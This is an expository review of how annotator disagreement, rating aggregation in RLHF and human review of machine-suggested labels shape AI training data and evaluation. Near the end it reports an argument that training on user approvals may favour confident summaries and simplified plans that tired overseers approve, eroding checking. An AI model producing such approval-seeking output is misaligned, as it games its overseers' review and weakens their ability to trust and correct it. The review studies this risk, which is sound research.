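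One system, Opt-ICL, came first overall in both tasks. Its developers trained a large language model on the competition data, then showed it examples of an annotator's earlier labels and asked it to predict that person's next one. They combined these individual predictions to get the proportions, as did the teams that came second and third. This suggests that modelling individuals is a good way to predict a group's answers, at least when the model has seen plenty of each person's labels.

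Opt-ICL's developers found that examples of earlier labels made a large difference, while demographic details made almost none. Another team used a smaller model without such examples and found that annotators' nationality and ethnicity did help. Smaller models performed best on the two datasets with only four annotators, who had explained their labels in writing.

On the irony data, Opt-ICL only modestly outperformed simple baselines. It predicted individual labels correctly about 71% of the time, compared with about 68% for always guessing the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that guess. Opt-ICL's predictions of the label proportions were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that gave every text the same proportions. A team that trained its model directly on the Manhattan distance, which the organisers used for scoring,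 tied with Opt-ICL on this measure, so knowing the scoring method in advance helped.

Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore couldn't show whether these systems can predict how new people would label something. A website would need such predictions to anticipate its users' reactions.

A model that matches its annotators better does not necessarily treat groups of people more fairly. In *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) compared training on majority labels with several methods that preserve the variation in annotators' labels, and found that these methods improved fairness in some configurations.

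The evidence favours soft labels as a default for subjective tasks, because they are simple and seem to reduce accuracy little, if at all. Modelling each annotator is worth the extra work when developers have many labels from each person or need to know who would disagree.

### When a single label is right

When a task has a correct answer, disagreement between annotators means that some of them are wrong. If three annotators sort the product name "semi-skimmed 2L" under milk and two sort it under soft drinks, the two have made a mistake, and a soft label of 60% milk would train the model to repeat it. The Dawid–Skene method suits this kind of task because it assumes, correctly here, that each item has a true label. Some researchers, however, would preserve annotators' differences for nearly every task. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, describes this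 "perspectivist" approach as keeping divergent opinions, and not only for the most subjective tasks.

A single label also makes sense under prescriptive guidelines, as Wang and colleagues note, because all the annotators have to apply the same rule. If a website's policy bans a particular slur, an annotator who allows a comment containing it has misapplied the policy, whatever they think of the word. The website also has to either remove the comment or leave it up, and even jury learning ends in a single verdict.

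But the majority can be wrong even when there is a single right answer. Whether a word is used as a coded slur is largely a question of fact, and in the example the 80% who see nothing wrong are uninformed. Soft labels and majority votes both handle this badly. A better approach is to ask the annotators who disagree for their reasons, or to send the comment to someone who knows the community, and then add the word to the guidelines.

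### Publishing the individual labels

Researchers who have the individual labels can calculate a majority label, a soft label or a Dawid–Skene estimate, but they can't recover the individual labels from a gold label. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore urge researchers to publish each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, and to document how they recruited the annotators. Plank makes the same case and has compiled a list of datasets that include individual labels.

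Prabhakaran and colleagues also recommend publishing annotators' demographic details, but only where researchers can do so responsibly. Removing names may not be enough to keep annotators anonymous. Their sentiment dataset had only one non-binary annotator and two Middle Eastern ones, and someone who knew that one of these people had taken part could easily pick out all of that person's answers. Researchers could release such details in broader categories, or only to people who agree to protect them.

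Rejected labels are also worth keeping, but they are rarely still available. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their study of spam filters and found only two that still included the answers from annotators removed as spammers and had enough labels per item. For the other datasets, outsiders can no longer check whether the removed annotators were spammers or just disagreed.

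## What do ratings of chatbot answers measure, and whose preferences does the model learn?

A rating of a chatbot's answer records what one person chose on one occasion. In RLHF, developers train a reward model on many such choices to give each answer a single score, which doesn't show whether the raters mildly agreed or were sharply divided. The chatbot then learns to give every user high-scoring answers. Whose preferences it learns depends on who the raters were and how developers combined their choices. Some researchers also doubt that many of the choices express a preference at all.

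### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns paired comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that a rater's probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one a rater prefers. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%. As Lambert points out, adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score has no meaning by itself. The gap between two excellent answers can be the same as the gap between two terrible ones.

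The reward model is usually a language model altered to output one number instead of text. It scores both answers in a comparison, and the formula converts the gap between the scores into a probability that the rater would choose the answer they did. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, which is 0.11 for a probability of 90% and 2.30 for 10%. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. If many raters compare the same two answers, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between their votes, so a 90–10 split gives ln(9), about 2.2.

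Developers usually discard the strength of each preference, but Meta used it when training Llama 2 to push the scores of the two answers further apart. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped this step because it helped less at larger scale.

### When raters are divided

Suppose that 70% of raters belong to a group whose members choose A over B 90% of the time, while the other 30% belong to a group whose members choose B 90% of the time. The share of all choices that go to A is:

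0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The best-fitting gap is ln(0.66 / 0.34), or about 0.66. Separate reward models for the two groups would learn gaps of +2.2 and −2.2. The pooled model therefore represents a mild preference for A, which neither group holds. Its gap also differs from the average of the two groups' gaps weighted by group size, which is 0.88.

A population in which everybody slightly prefers A would produce the same 66–34 split, so collecting more votes wouldn't reveal the division. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that developers cannot identify hidden types of rater from choices between two answers and need rankings of three or more. In this simple example, developers could also ask each rater twice and record who chose what. Raters would repeat their choice 82% of the time in the divided population but only 55% of the time in the uniform one, provided they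 didn't remember their first answer.

The last step of RLHF can turn a mild preference into near-certainty. It rewards the chatbot for high scores but penalises it for departing from its starting point. In theory, optimal training multiplies the odds of giving A rather than B by e^(gap/λ), where the gap is A's score minus B's and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the gap is about 0.66, a chatbot that starts out equally likely to give either answer will give A 66% of the time when λ is 1 and 99.9% of the time when λ is 0.1, so people who prefer B will almost never get it in the second case. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns that this step can magnify errors that look minor in the reward model.

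Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO has the same problem, because it contains no theory of whose preferences count.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

Halpern and colleagues treat preference training as an election among answers. They explain that Bradley–Terry training ranks the answers to a request by their Borda scores if it has unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative.

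Suppose a user asks whether a recent protest was justified. Answer A takes a side, B sets out both sides, and C is a refusal. Sixty percent of raters prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40% prefer B to C and C to A, because they would rather see a refusal than a one-sided answer.

| Answer | Borda score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| A (takes a side) | 60% | 2 |
| B (sets out both sides) | 70% | 1 |
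| C (declines) | 20% | 0 |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, but B gets the highest reward. The Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers over answers with strong but narrower support, and critics say this rewards blandness. Here the result seems reasonable, since B is everyone's first or second choice and 40% rank A last.

However, many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model. Halpern and colleagues show that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. Under that rule A comes first, so this apparent data-cleaning step changes which answer the chatbot learns to give.

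The Borda ranking also depends on which other answers raters see. If the developers leave out the refusal, A beats B by 60% to 40%. If they keep the refusal but include A in four slightly different wordings, A overtakes B (54% against 52%), although no rater's preferences have changed. Such near-copies are common when a language model writes the answers.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A best falsely ranked the refusal above B, B's score would fall to 40% and A would win.

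### Are the ratings preferences at all?

Voting rules assume that people have preferences to combine. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings don't express a preference. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, in which some people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

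Ratings of chatbot answers can be classified by how stable the opinions behind them are. The least stable are non-attitudes, which come from people who have no opinion but have to answer. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot, carry some information but can change with the wording of the question. Genuine preferences stay much the same over time and across wordings. Some ratings are also artefacts of a confusing task or careless reading.

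Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these types in two datasets. In PRISM, participants scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person gave the same routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

These cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Some of the inconsistency may also simply reflect which answers appeared together. PRISM's participants saw up to four opening answers at once, so a rater might give the same routine greeting 100 next to worse replies and 10 next to better ones. That rater would have a stable preference and would compare answers consistently, and most reward models learn from comparisons.

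This objection applies less to the other dataset, PluriHarms, because its 100 annotators scored how harmful requests were, from 0 to 100, instead of scoring competing answers. On three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version.

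Less consistent annotators were also more lenient. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half. Purely random errors would not normally shift scores in one direction like this. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

Filtering out inconsistent annotators does not necessarily improve the verdicts, because it could favour people who call everything harmful. An annotator who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while one who tries to separate worrying requests from dangerous ones will use the middle of the scale and vary more. Removing the same number of annotators at random would also flip some close votes, so the 18.6% needs to be compared with the share flipped that way.

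Filtering can also remove sincere uncertainty. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a common medicine is lethal. The question could come from a worried parent or someone planning harm, and a thoughtful annotator might score the request 40 one week and 65 the next. Together, the scores show that the request is borderline, which is what the chatbot should learn. Removing the annotator discards that information, along with their firm judgements about other requests.

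Ghafouri and colleagues accept that weak preferences are informative. They recommend excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes and interpreting constructed preferences with caution, but they admit that the two categories overlap. It would be safer to let raters say that they have no preference, and to give doubtful ratings less weight instead of excluding raters entirely. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting improves reward models.

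Consistency checks also don't detect when raters understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean comforting. Both can be consistent, but combining their ratings mixes two qualities.

### Could a rater's passing state bias the ratings?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could push many people's ratings in the same direction. They hypothesize that raters under prolonged strain, such as from reading about abuse or suicide, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If strained raters share this tendency, collecting more ratings under the same conditions won't remove the resulting bias.

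In one of their illustrations, a fifth of ratings come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. That answer's overall share of choices rises by 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. Moving from an even split to 53–47 creates a score gap of 0.12. With λ at 0.1, the chatbot would then give the favoured answer 77% of the time instead of 50%.

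Shared conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If raters work in groups of 200, and ratings within each group have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

The paper shows that such a bias could survive training if it exists, but not that it exists. Its numbers are assumptions, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing chatbot answers. One of their five predictions is that raters' liking for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing material, but only companies with the rating records can check this. Outsiders can test whether a chatbot is unusually comforting about distress, but its developer may have designed it that way. A company could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning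 some raters a batch of distressing material and then giving all raters the same comparisons.

### PRISM

Few public preference datasets record who the raters are, but *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) does so in detail. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial where they lived.

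Up to four models answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", without seeing the number it produced. They then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. The researchers gave them no guidelines about what makes a good answer, because they wanted the participants' own opinions.

Participants first said in a survey what they wanted from a chatbot. These preferences correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer, perhaps because the reasons depended on the conversation. Asking people for general principles may therefore produce a different chatbot from asking the same people to rate answers.

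PRISM includes samples from the United Kingdom and the United States that roughly match each country's census by age, ethnicity and gender. The full dataset still overrepresents white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English. Companies' rater pools have also been skewed. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) cites research in which about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi, while Anthropic's were largely white.

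### A panel chosen by lottery

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used PRISM to test whether more representative raters produce a different model. They borrowed sortition, which fills a citizens' assembly by lottery so that its members resemble the population. Their algorithm created a lottery over panels of 145 raters, with each panel roughly matching US adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age.

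For the "hard panel", the researchers drew one panel and trained a model only on its members' ratings. For the "soft panel", they kept all the raters but weighted each one by their chance of being drawn for the panel. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and compared them on 3,000 questions. The questions came from 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 US adults had helped write in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 ranked the five models' answers to each question five times. The table's last column gives the average number of other models each one beat.

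| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Models beaten (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.49 |

The judge preferred the hard-panel model to the unweighted one 61.8% of the time. The soft-panel model beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time.

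Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters bring a model closer to the public's values, but repeated training on fewer comparisons could explain their results at least as well. They prove that the soft panel's training objective equals the average of the hard panel's over all possible draws, so the two models should have performed about equally well if representativeness caused most of the gain. Instead, the trained models with fewer comparisons did better. All of them had the same number of training steps, so the hard-panel model went through its comparisons about 20 times on average, while the unweighted model went through its own twice.

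When the researchers retrained the hard-panel and US-sample models for fewer steps, the models ranked in the same order, but the hard-panel model still went through its data about 12 times. The researchers also drew only one hard panel, so its result could have been luck. None of the five models was trained on ratings from 145 people drawn without quotas, a comparison that would have separated the effect of representativeness from that of a small dataset.

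The soft-panel and unweighted models used the same comparisons, so the 52.0% result is better evidence about representativeness. But the soft panel also corrected for some people supplying more comparisons than others, which may explain part of the small gain.

The panel was also less American than a reader would expect from its quotas. Only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US studies, and 27 from the UK ones. A retired Protestant in Britain may not share the views of one in Texas. The quotas covered one characteristic at a time, so a panel could have the right share of women and of retired people without including a retired woman. They did not cover politics, although annotators' beliefs have sometimes predicted their labels better than demographics have.

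Even a perfectly representative panel would not resolve disagreements among the public. If people split 70–30, the panel will too, and training will then favour what the 70% prefer.

### Training on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested how much a model's behavior depends on which group supplies the ratings. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Starting from seven base models, they then trained separate versions on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the trained models' answers.

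Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than those trained on men's. Training on the full set of toxicity ratings lowered the score by 0.242, about seven times as much. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white and Black participants' ratings differed by 0.046 on the same measure.

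GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for emotional awareness, and its standard may be closer to one group's than to another's, so the scores don't show that white or liberal raters produce a better chatbot. Black participants had already rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than white participants did, so the groups probably had different standards. Asking members of each group to rate the finished models would show whether training on a group's ratings serves that group better. People within each group also disagreed a great deal about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44.

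How the researchers combined the ratings made a larger difference than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, averaging them by 0.229, and taking a majority vote by 0.158. Using only the answers on which all raters agreed lowered it by 0.039, but raters disagreed on about 85% of answers, so this left little data. The majority vote probably did badly because each answer had only about three raters and five possible scores, so there was often no majority. These results favour keeping or averaging the ratings, but they measure toxicity, so they don't show that the model represented minority views any better.

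*DiverValue-Bench* (2025) tests how well models suit 1,396 users in 74 countries and regions. It finds that average scores can hide large differences between groups. Some countries have so few users that possible problems found there would need to be confirmed with a larger sample.

### One model, several models or a vote

Developers can handle disagreement among raters in several ways. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) distinguishes pooling everyone's data to train one model, as RLHF usually does, from modelling each person's preferences separately and then either taking a vote among the models or merging them. A company can also keep the models separate and give each user answers that suit them.

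The table gives the probability that a person in the earlier example of two groups would prefer the answer they receive to the alternative.

| Arrangement | Larger group (70%) | Smaller group (30%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model that always gives A | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| One model that gives A 70% of the time and B 30% | 66% | 34% | 56% |
| A separate model for each group | 90% | 90% | 90% |

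Separate models do best here, but the company has to know what each user wants. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one reward model can infer a new person's preferences from a few examples. Adapting to each person makes sense for tone or length, which mainly affect the user. It makes much less sense for requests that could harm someone else, since a person who wants help with a crime would get a more willing assistant. Adapting also requires stable differences in what people value. If raters disagreed because they understood "helpful" differently, Ghafouri and colleagues would fix the question instead.

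When everyone has to share one model, developers can still give minorities some influence. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) argues that picking a winner separately for each prompt produces a model that reflects only the majority, and looks for rules that give each group influence in proportion to its size over a series of decisions. In the table, sharing A and B in proportion makes each person in the larger group lose as much satisfaction as each person in the smaller group gains, so overall satisfaction falls. Proportional influence would reduce satisfaction less if the groups cared about different requests and each could get its way on the ones that mattered most to it.

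Other researchers start from properties that any fair rule should have. One is Pareto optimality, which means that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the model should rank the preferred answer higher. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes earlier research in which reward models of a restricted form could violate even this property. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), a suitable reweighting of the Bradley–Terry loss can enforce it.

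An explicit voting rule does not necessarily protect minorities. A maximal lottery chooses among options at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative would beat the lottery in expected pairwise votes. In the 70–30 example, it would always choose A. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied such lotteries to ranking chatbots and found that they can favour models that do very badly for some groups of users. The paper proposes "robust lotteries", which are designed to make the worst-case result as good as possible if the mix of raters changes.

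*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every method of training on preferences implies a rule for combining people's preferences, so developers cannot avoid choosing one. The Borda rule favors broadly acceptable answers, which is defensible for contested questions that call for a single answer, but developers should choose it deliberately, not just because the training formula implies it.

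## What goes wrong when people review a machine's suggestions?

People who review a machine's suggestions miss many of its mistakes, and on questions of judgement their answers move towards the machine's. Review can still improve the labels, mainly when the reviewer is better at the task than the machine.

The usual arrangement in labelling is pre-annotation, in which developers have a model propose a label for each item and a person accepts or corrects it. An annotator of toxic comments, for example, might open each comment with "toxic" or "not toxic" already selected. Developers hope confirming a label will take less time than choosing one. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators can undercorrect, by accepting a wrong suggestion, or overcorrect, by changing a right one.

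### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see, so it depends on when the suggestion appears. Automation bias is their tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it depends on where they think the suggestion came from. The two often occur together.

Automation bias and anchoring can occur separately. An annotator who decides that a comment is toxic, then gives way when the software calls it harmless, shows automation bias but not anchoring, because they had already formed a view. If another annotator sees a colleague's label first and drifts towards it, that is anchoring, but no machine is involved. Asking people to decide before they see the suggestion should prevent anchoring, but they may still defer to the machine afterwards. An experiment that only compares people with and without suggestions measures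 both effects together.

Annotators are sometimes right to defer to a machine. If a model is right 95% of the time and the annotator 80%, the annotator will do better by following it, unless they can tell which of its answers are wrong.

### Labelling conversations with a model's help

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how suggestions change people's labels on a subjective task. They mainly used 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Annotators recruited through Prolific ticked whichever of 20 labels applied to an excerpt, such as "Family & Friends" when a speaker mentioned relatives as a factor in a health decision. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

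A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw labels that GPT-4 had proposed, each in a different form:

- a list headed "Suggested tags";
- the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI";
- labels already highlighted on the form.

The researchers repeated the plain-list condition with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and with 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston. In total, 410 annotators took part, each in only one condition, and supplied more than 7,000 annotations.

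In the control group, which did not see GPT-4's proposed labels, the majority chose 40% of them. In the groups that saw the proposals, the majority chose 81–87%. All five annotators chose 8% of the proposed labels in the control group and 28–38% in the other groups, with the highest share when the labels were already highlighted.

The suggestions did not save time. The control group took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, and the groups with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds. Some of the extra time may have gone to answering a question that asked them to rate the suggestions. Assisted annotators felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on test questions with clear answers.

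Annotators accepted the suggestions at a similar rate whether or not the heading mentioned AI. Some who saw the plain heading may have guessed that the suggestions came from AI, but anchoring, or trust in anything the form recommends, still fits the result at least as well as a particular deference to machines does.

The change was large enough to affect what a reader would conclude from the conversations. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for a health decision in the control group's labels, with 4 excerpts, but it had 19 among annotators who saw GPT-4's plain list.

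This doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse. With 20 labels to consider, people working alone can easily overlook some that apply, and a suggestion may remind them. Schroeder and colleagues compared the assisted labels with those of an unassisted crowd, whose labels weren't necessarily correct. Community workers had earlier labelled quotes from these conversations using the same list of themes. Comparing both crowds' labels with theirs would help show whether the suggestions informed people or misled them.

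### Testing a model on labels it suggested

The experiment also shows how pre-annotation can inflate a model's test score. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 when measured against the control group's labels, but 0.79 when measured against the labels of people who had seen its plain list of suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, but the reviewers who had seen the suggestions chose labels closer to them.

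Suppose a model agrees with independent annotators on 70 of 100 comments. Reviewers who see the model's labels keep those 70 and also accept 15 of the 30 that independent annotators would have rejected. The model now matches the reviewed gold labels on 85 comments.

This can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a second model agrees with the independent annotators on 80 comments, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. It will match about 80% of the 85 gold labels that the reviewers got right, but only 20% of the 15 they got wrong, for a total of 71. The second model is better, but it scores 14 points lower than the first.

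Real models share some of their mistakes, so this reversal would be less extreme, but other models' scores would be inflated too. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama against GPT-4's labels, it reached 0.62, well above what either model scored against labels from unassisted people. Labels influenced by one of these models would therefore probably inflate the other's score. Developers can avoid the problem by having people label the test set without suggestions, even if they use pre-annotation for the much larger training set.

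### Does assistance remove disagreement?

Higher agreement among assisted annotators could mean that the suggestions removed careless differences or suppressed reasonable ones. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, tried to distinguish these effects in a pilot study of surveillance-style video. Annotators had to mark where each event began and ended, name it, and say whether it was normal or abnormal. The guide defined abnormal events as criminal, accidental or catastrophic, which left much to the annotators' judgement.

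The 18 annotators were unpaid volunteers from a university. Each labelled ten videos, five from scratch and five with a timeline that a model had already divided into labelled segments. Six people labelled each of the 30 videos, for a total of 180 sessions. The researchers balanced the order of the two conditions so that practice would not favour either one.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
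|---|---|---|
| Average time per video (seconds) | 190 | 146 |
| Agreement between pairs of annotators (1 = perfect) | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Spread of start times | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Spread of end times | 2.10 | 1.21 |
| Variety of event labels (entropy) | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Variety of normal/abnormal labels (entropy) | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Assistance made the work 23% faster (95% confidence interval: 12% to 33%). This probably differs from the result for the conversations because marking events on a timeline is fiddly, and a suggested segment saves some of that work. Ticking a box is already quick, and a list of suggestions gives the annotator more to read.

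The annotators also revised the suggestions heavily. They left only 24% of the segments unchanged, moved the boundaries of 65% and relabelled 50%, but deleted none. They may have been adjusting the model's segments and labels instead of forming their own view of the video.

Gutiérrez and colleagues interpret the results as mainly a tidying of boundaries, with little change in the variety of labels. They stress that the study is too small to rule out subtler anchoring. Their evidence on labels is weaker still because of how they measured variety. Entropy is higher when a video's labels are spread more evenly across categories:

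H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the share of a video's time, pooled across annotators, that has label c. If everyone agrees that the first half of a video is normal and the second half abnormal, the two labels have equal shares, so entropy is high even though nobody disagrees. Disagreement could therefore fall a lot while entropy barely changed.

The agreement score compares labels in blocks of 25 seconds, which are too long to capture most boundary shifts of a second or two, so the rise from 0.62 to 0.67 probably reflects more than neater boundaries. A clearer test would compare the labels that different people gave to the same moment, with many more people per video.

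### Which mistakes reviewers catch

Neither experiment had correct answers to check against, but Beck and colleagues used a factual task that did. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the statement was correct. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves so they could control the errors.

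How many errors people caught depended mostly on the kind of error. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. Of the people reviewing, 79% rejected a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know those rules.

In one study, people were less likely to reject a suggestion if they then had to supply the right value. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so accuracy did not fall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did seeing three right or three wrong suggestions at the start. People with negative attitudes to AI were more accurate than enthusiasts because they let fewer errors through. Everyone saw suggestions, so the study can't show how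 people would have done without them.

### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer removes some errors and adds others. If a share e of the suggestions is wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share s of the right ones, the share that is wrong afterwards is:

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors leaves 70. If the same reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the 900 correct suggestions, that adds 9 errors, for a total of 79, or 7.9% of the labels. The developer can truthfully report that a person checked every label, even though the review reduced the number of errors by only about a fifth.

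The benefit shrinks as the model improves, as the table shows for reviewers who spoil 1% of correct suggestions.

| Wrong before review | Wrong after review (30% caught) | Wrong after review (80% caught) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 7.9% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.2% |

Review makes the labels worse when e is below s / (s + c), where e is the share of the machine's suggestions that are wrong, s is the share of correct suggestions the reviewer spoils, and c is the share of wrong suggestions the reviewer corrects. If a reviewer spoils 1% of correct suggestions and catches 30% of errors, review makes the labels worse when fewer than about 3.2% of suggestions are wrong. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the threshold is about 1.2%. Here all errors count as equally serious. A company might accept more spoiled labels if the errors its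 reviewers catch are dangerous.

### When does a reviewer help?

The best general evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

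When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. One team found both patterns in experiments with an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. In classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, still below the AI's 73% alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

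Most of that research predates the wide use of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer studies, and the pattern was much the same. Across 420 papers, people with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results were better in studies where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those studies also differed in other ways, so the division of work may not be the reason.

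Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is not two separate pieces of evidence. The radiologists did perform better when they had information that the AI lacked, which suggests that reviewers are most useful when they can add such information.

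### Does checking wear down the checker?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that relying on automation erodes the skills people need to check it. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare cases that need a person. They say people who oversee AI agents get less practice at the underlying task, lose track of what the agents are doing, and start to approve their actions out of habit.

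They then extend the argument to training. If a developer treats approvals as evidence of success, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that a tired user will approve. That would weaken the next round of checking and make its approvals even worse training data.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The paper cites an observational study of possible skill loss among doctors who used AI in colonoscopies, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. The first can't rule out other causes, and the second didn't measure lost skill directly. Other research it reviews found that people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and that experienced programmers assumed code was correct if it passed automated tests. This shows that people often check badly, but not that checking made them worse at it. The final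 step, from weak approvals to a worse model, is an inference, and the paper calls the loop "potential".

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way. This reply is less convincing for pre-annotation, where each item is usually small and doesn't change during review.

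Pre-annotation can create a similar loop even if nobody loses any skill. Suppose a filter marks comments containing a coded slur as harmless, and most reviewers don't know the word and accept the label. The developer adds these comments to the training set, and the next version marks the slur as harmless with more confidence. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors from pre-annotation were more systematic than the errors people made working alone, so they were less likely to cancel out.

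### Comparing the remedies

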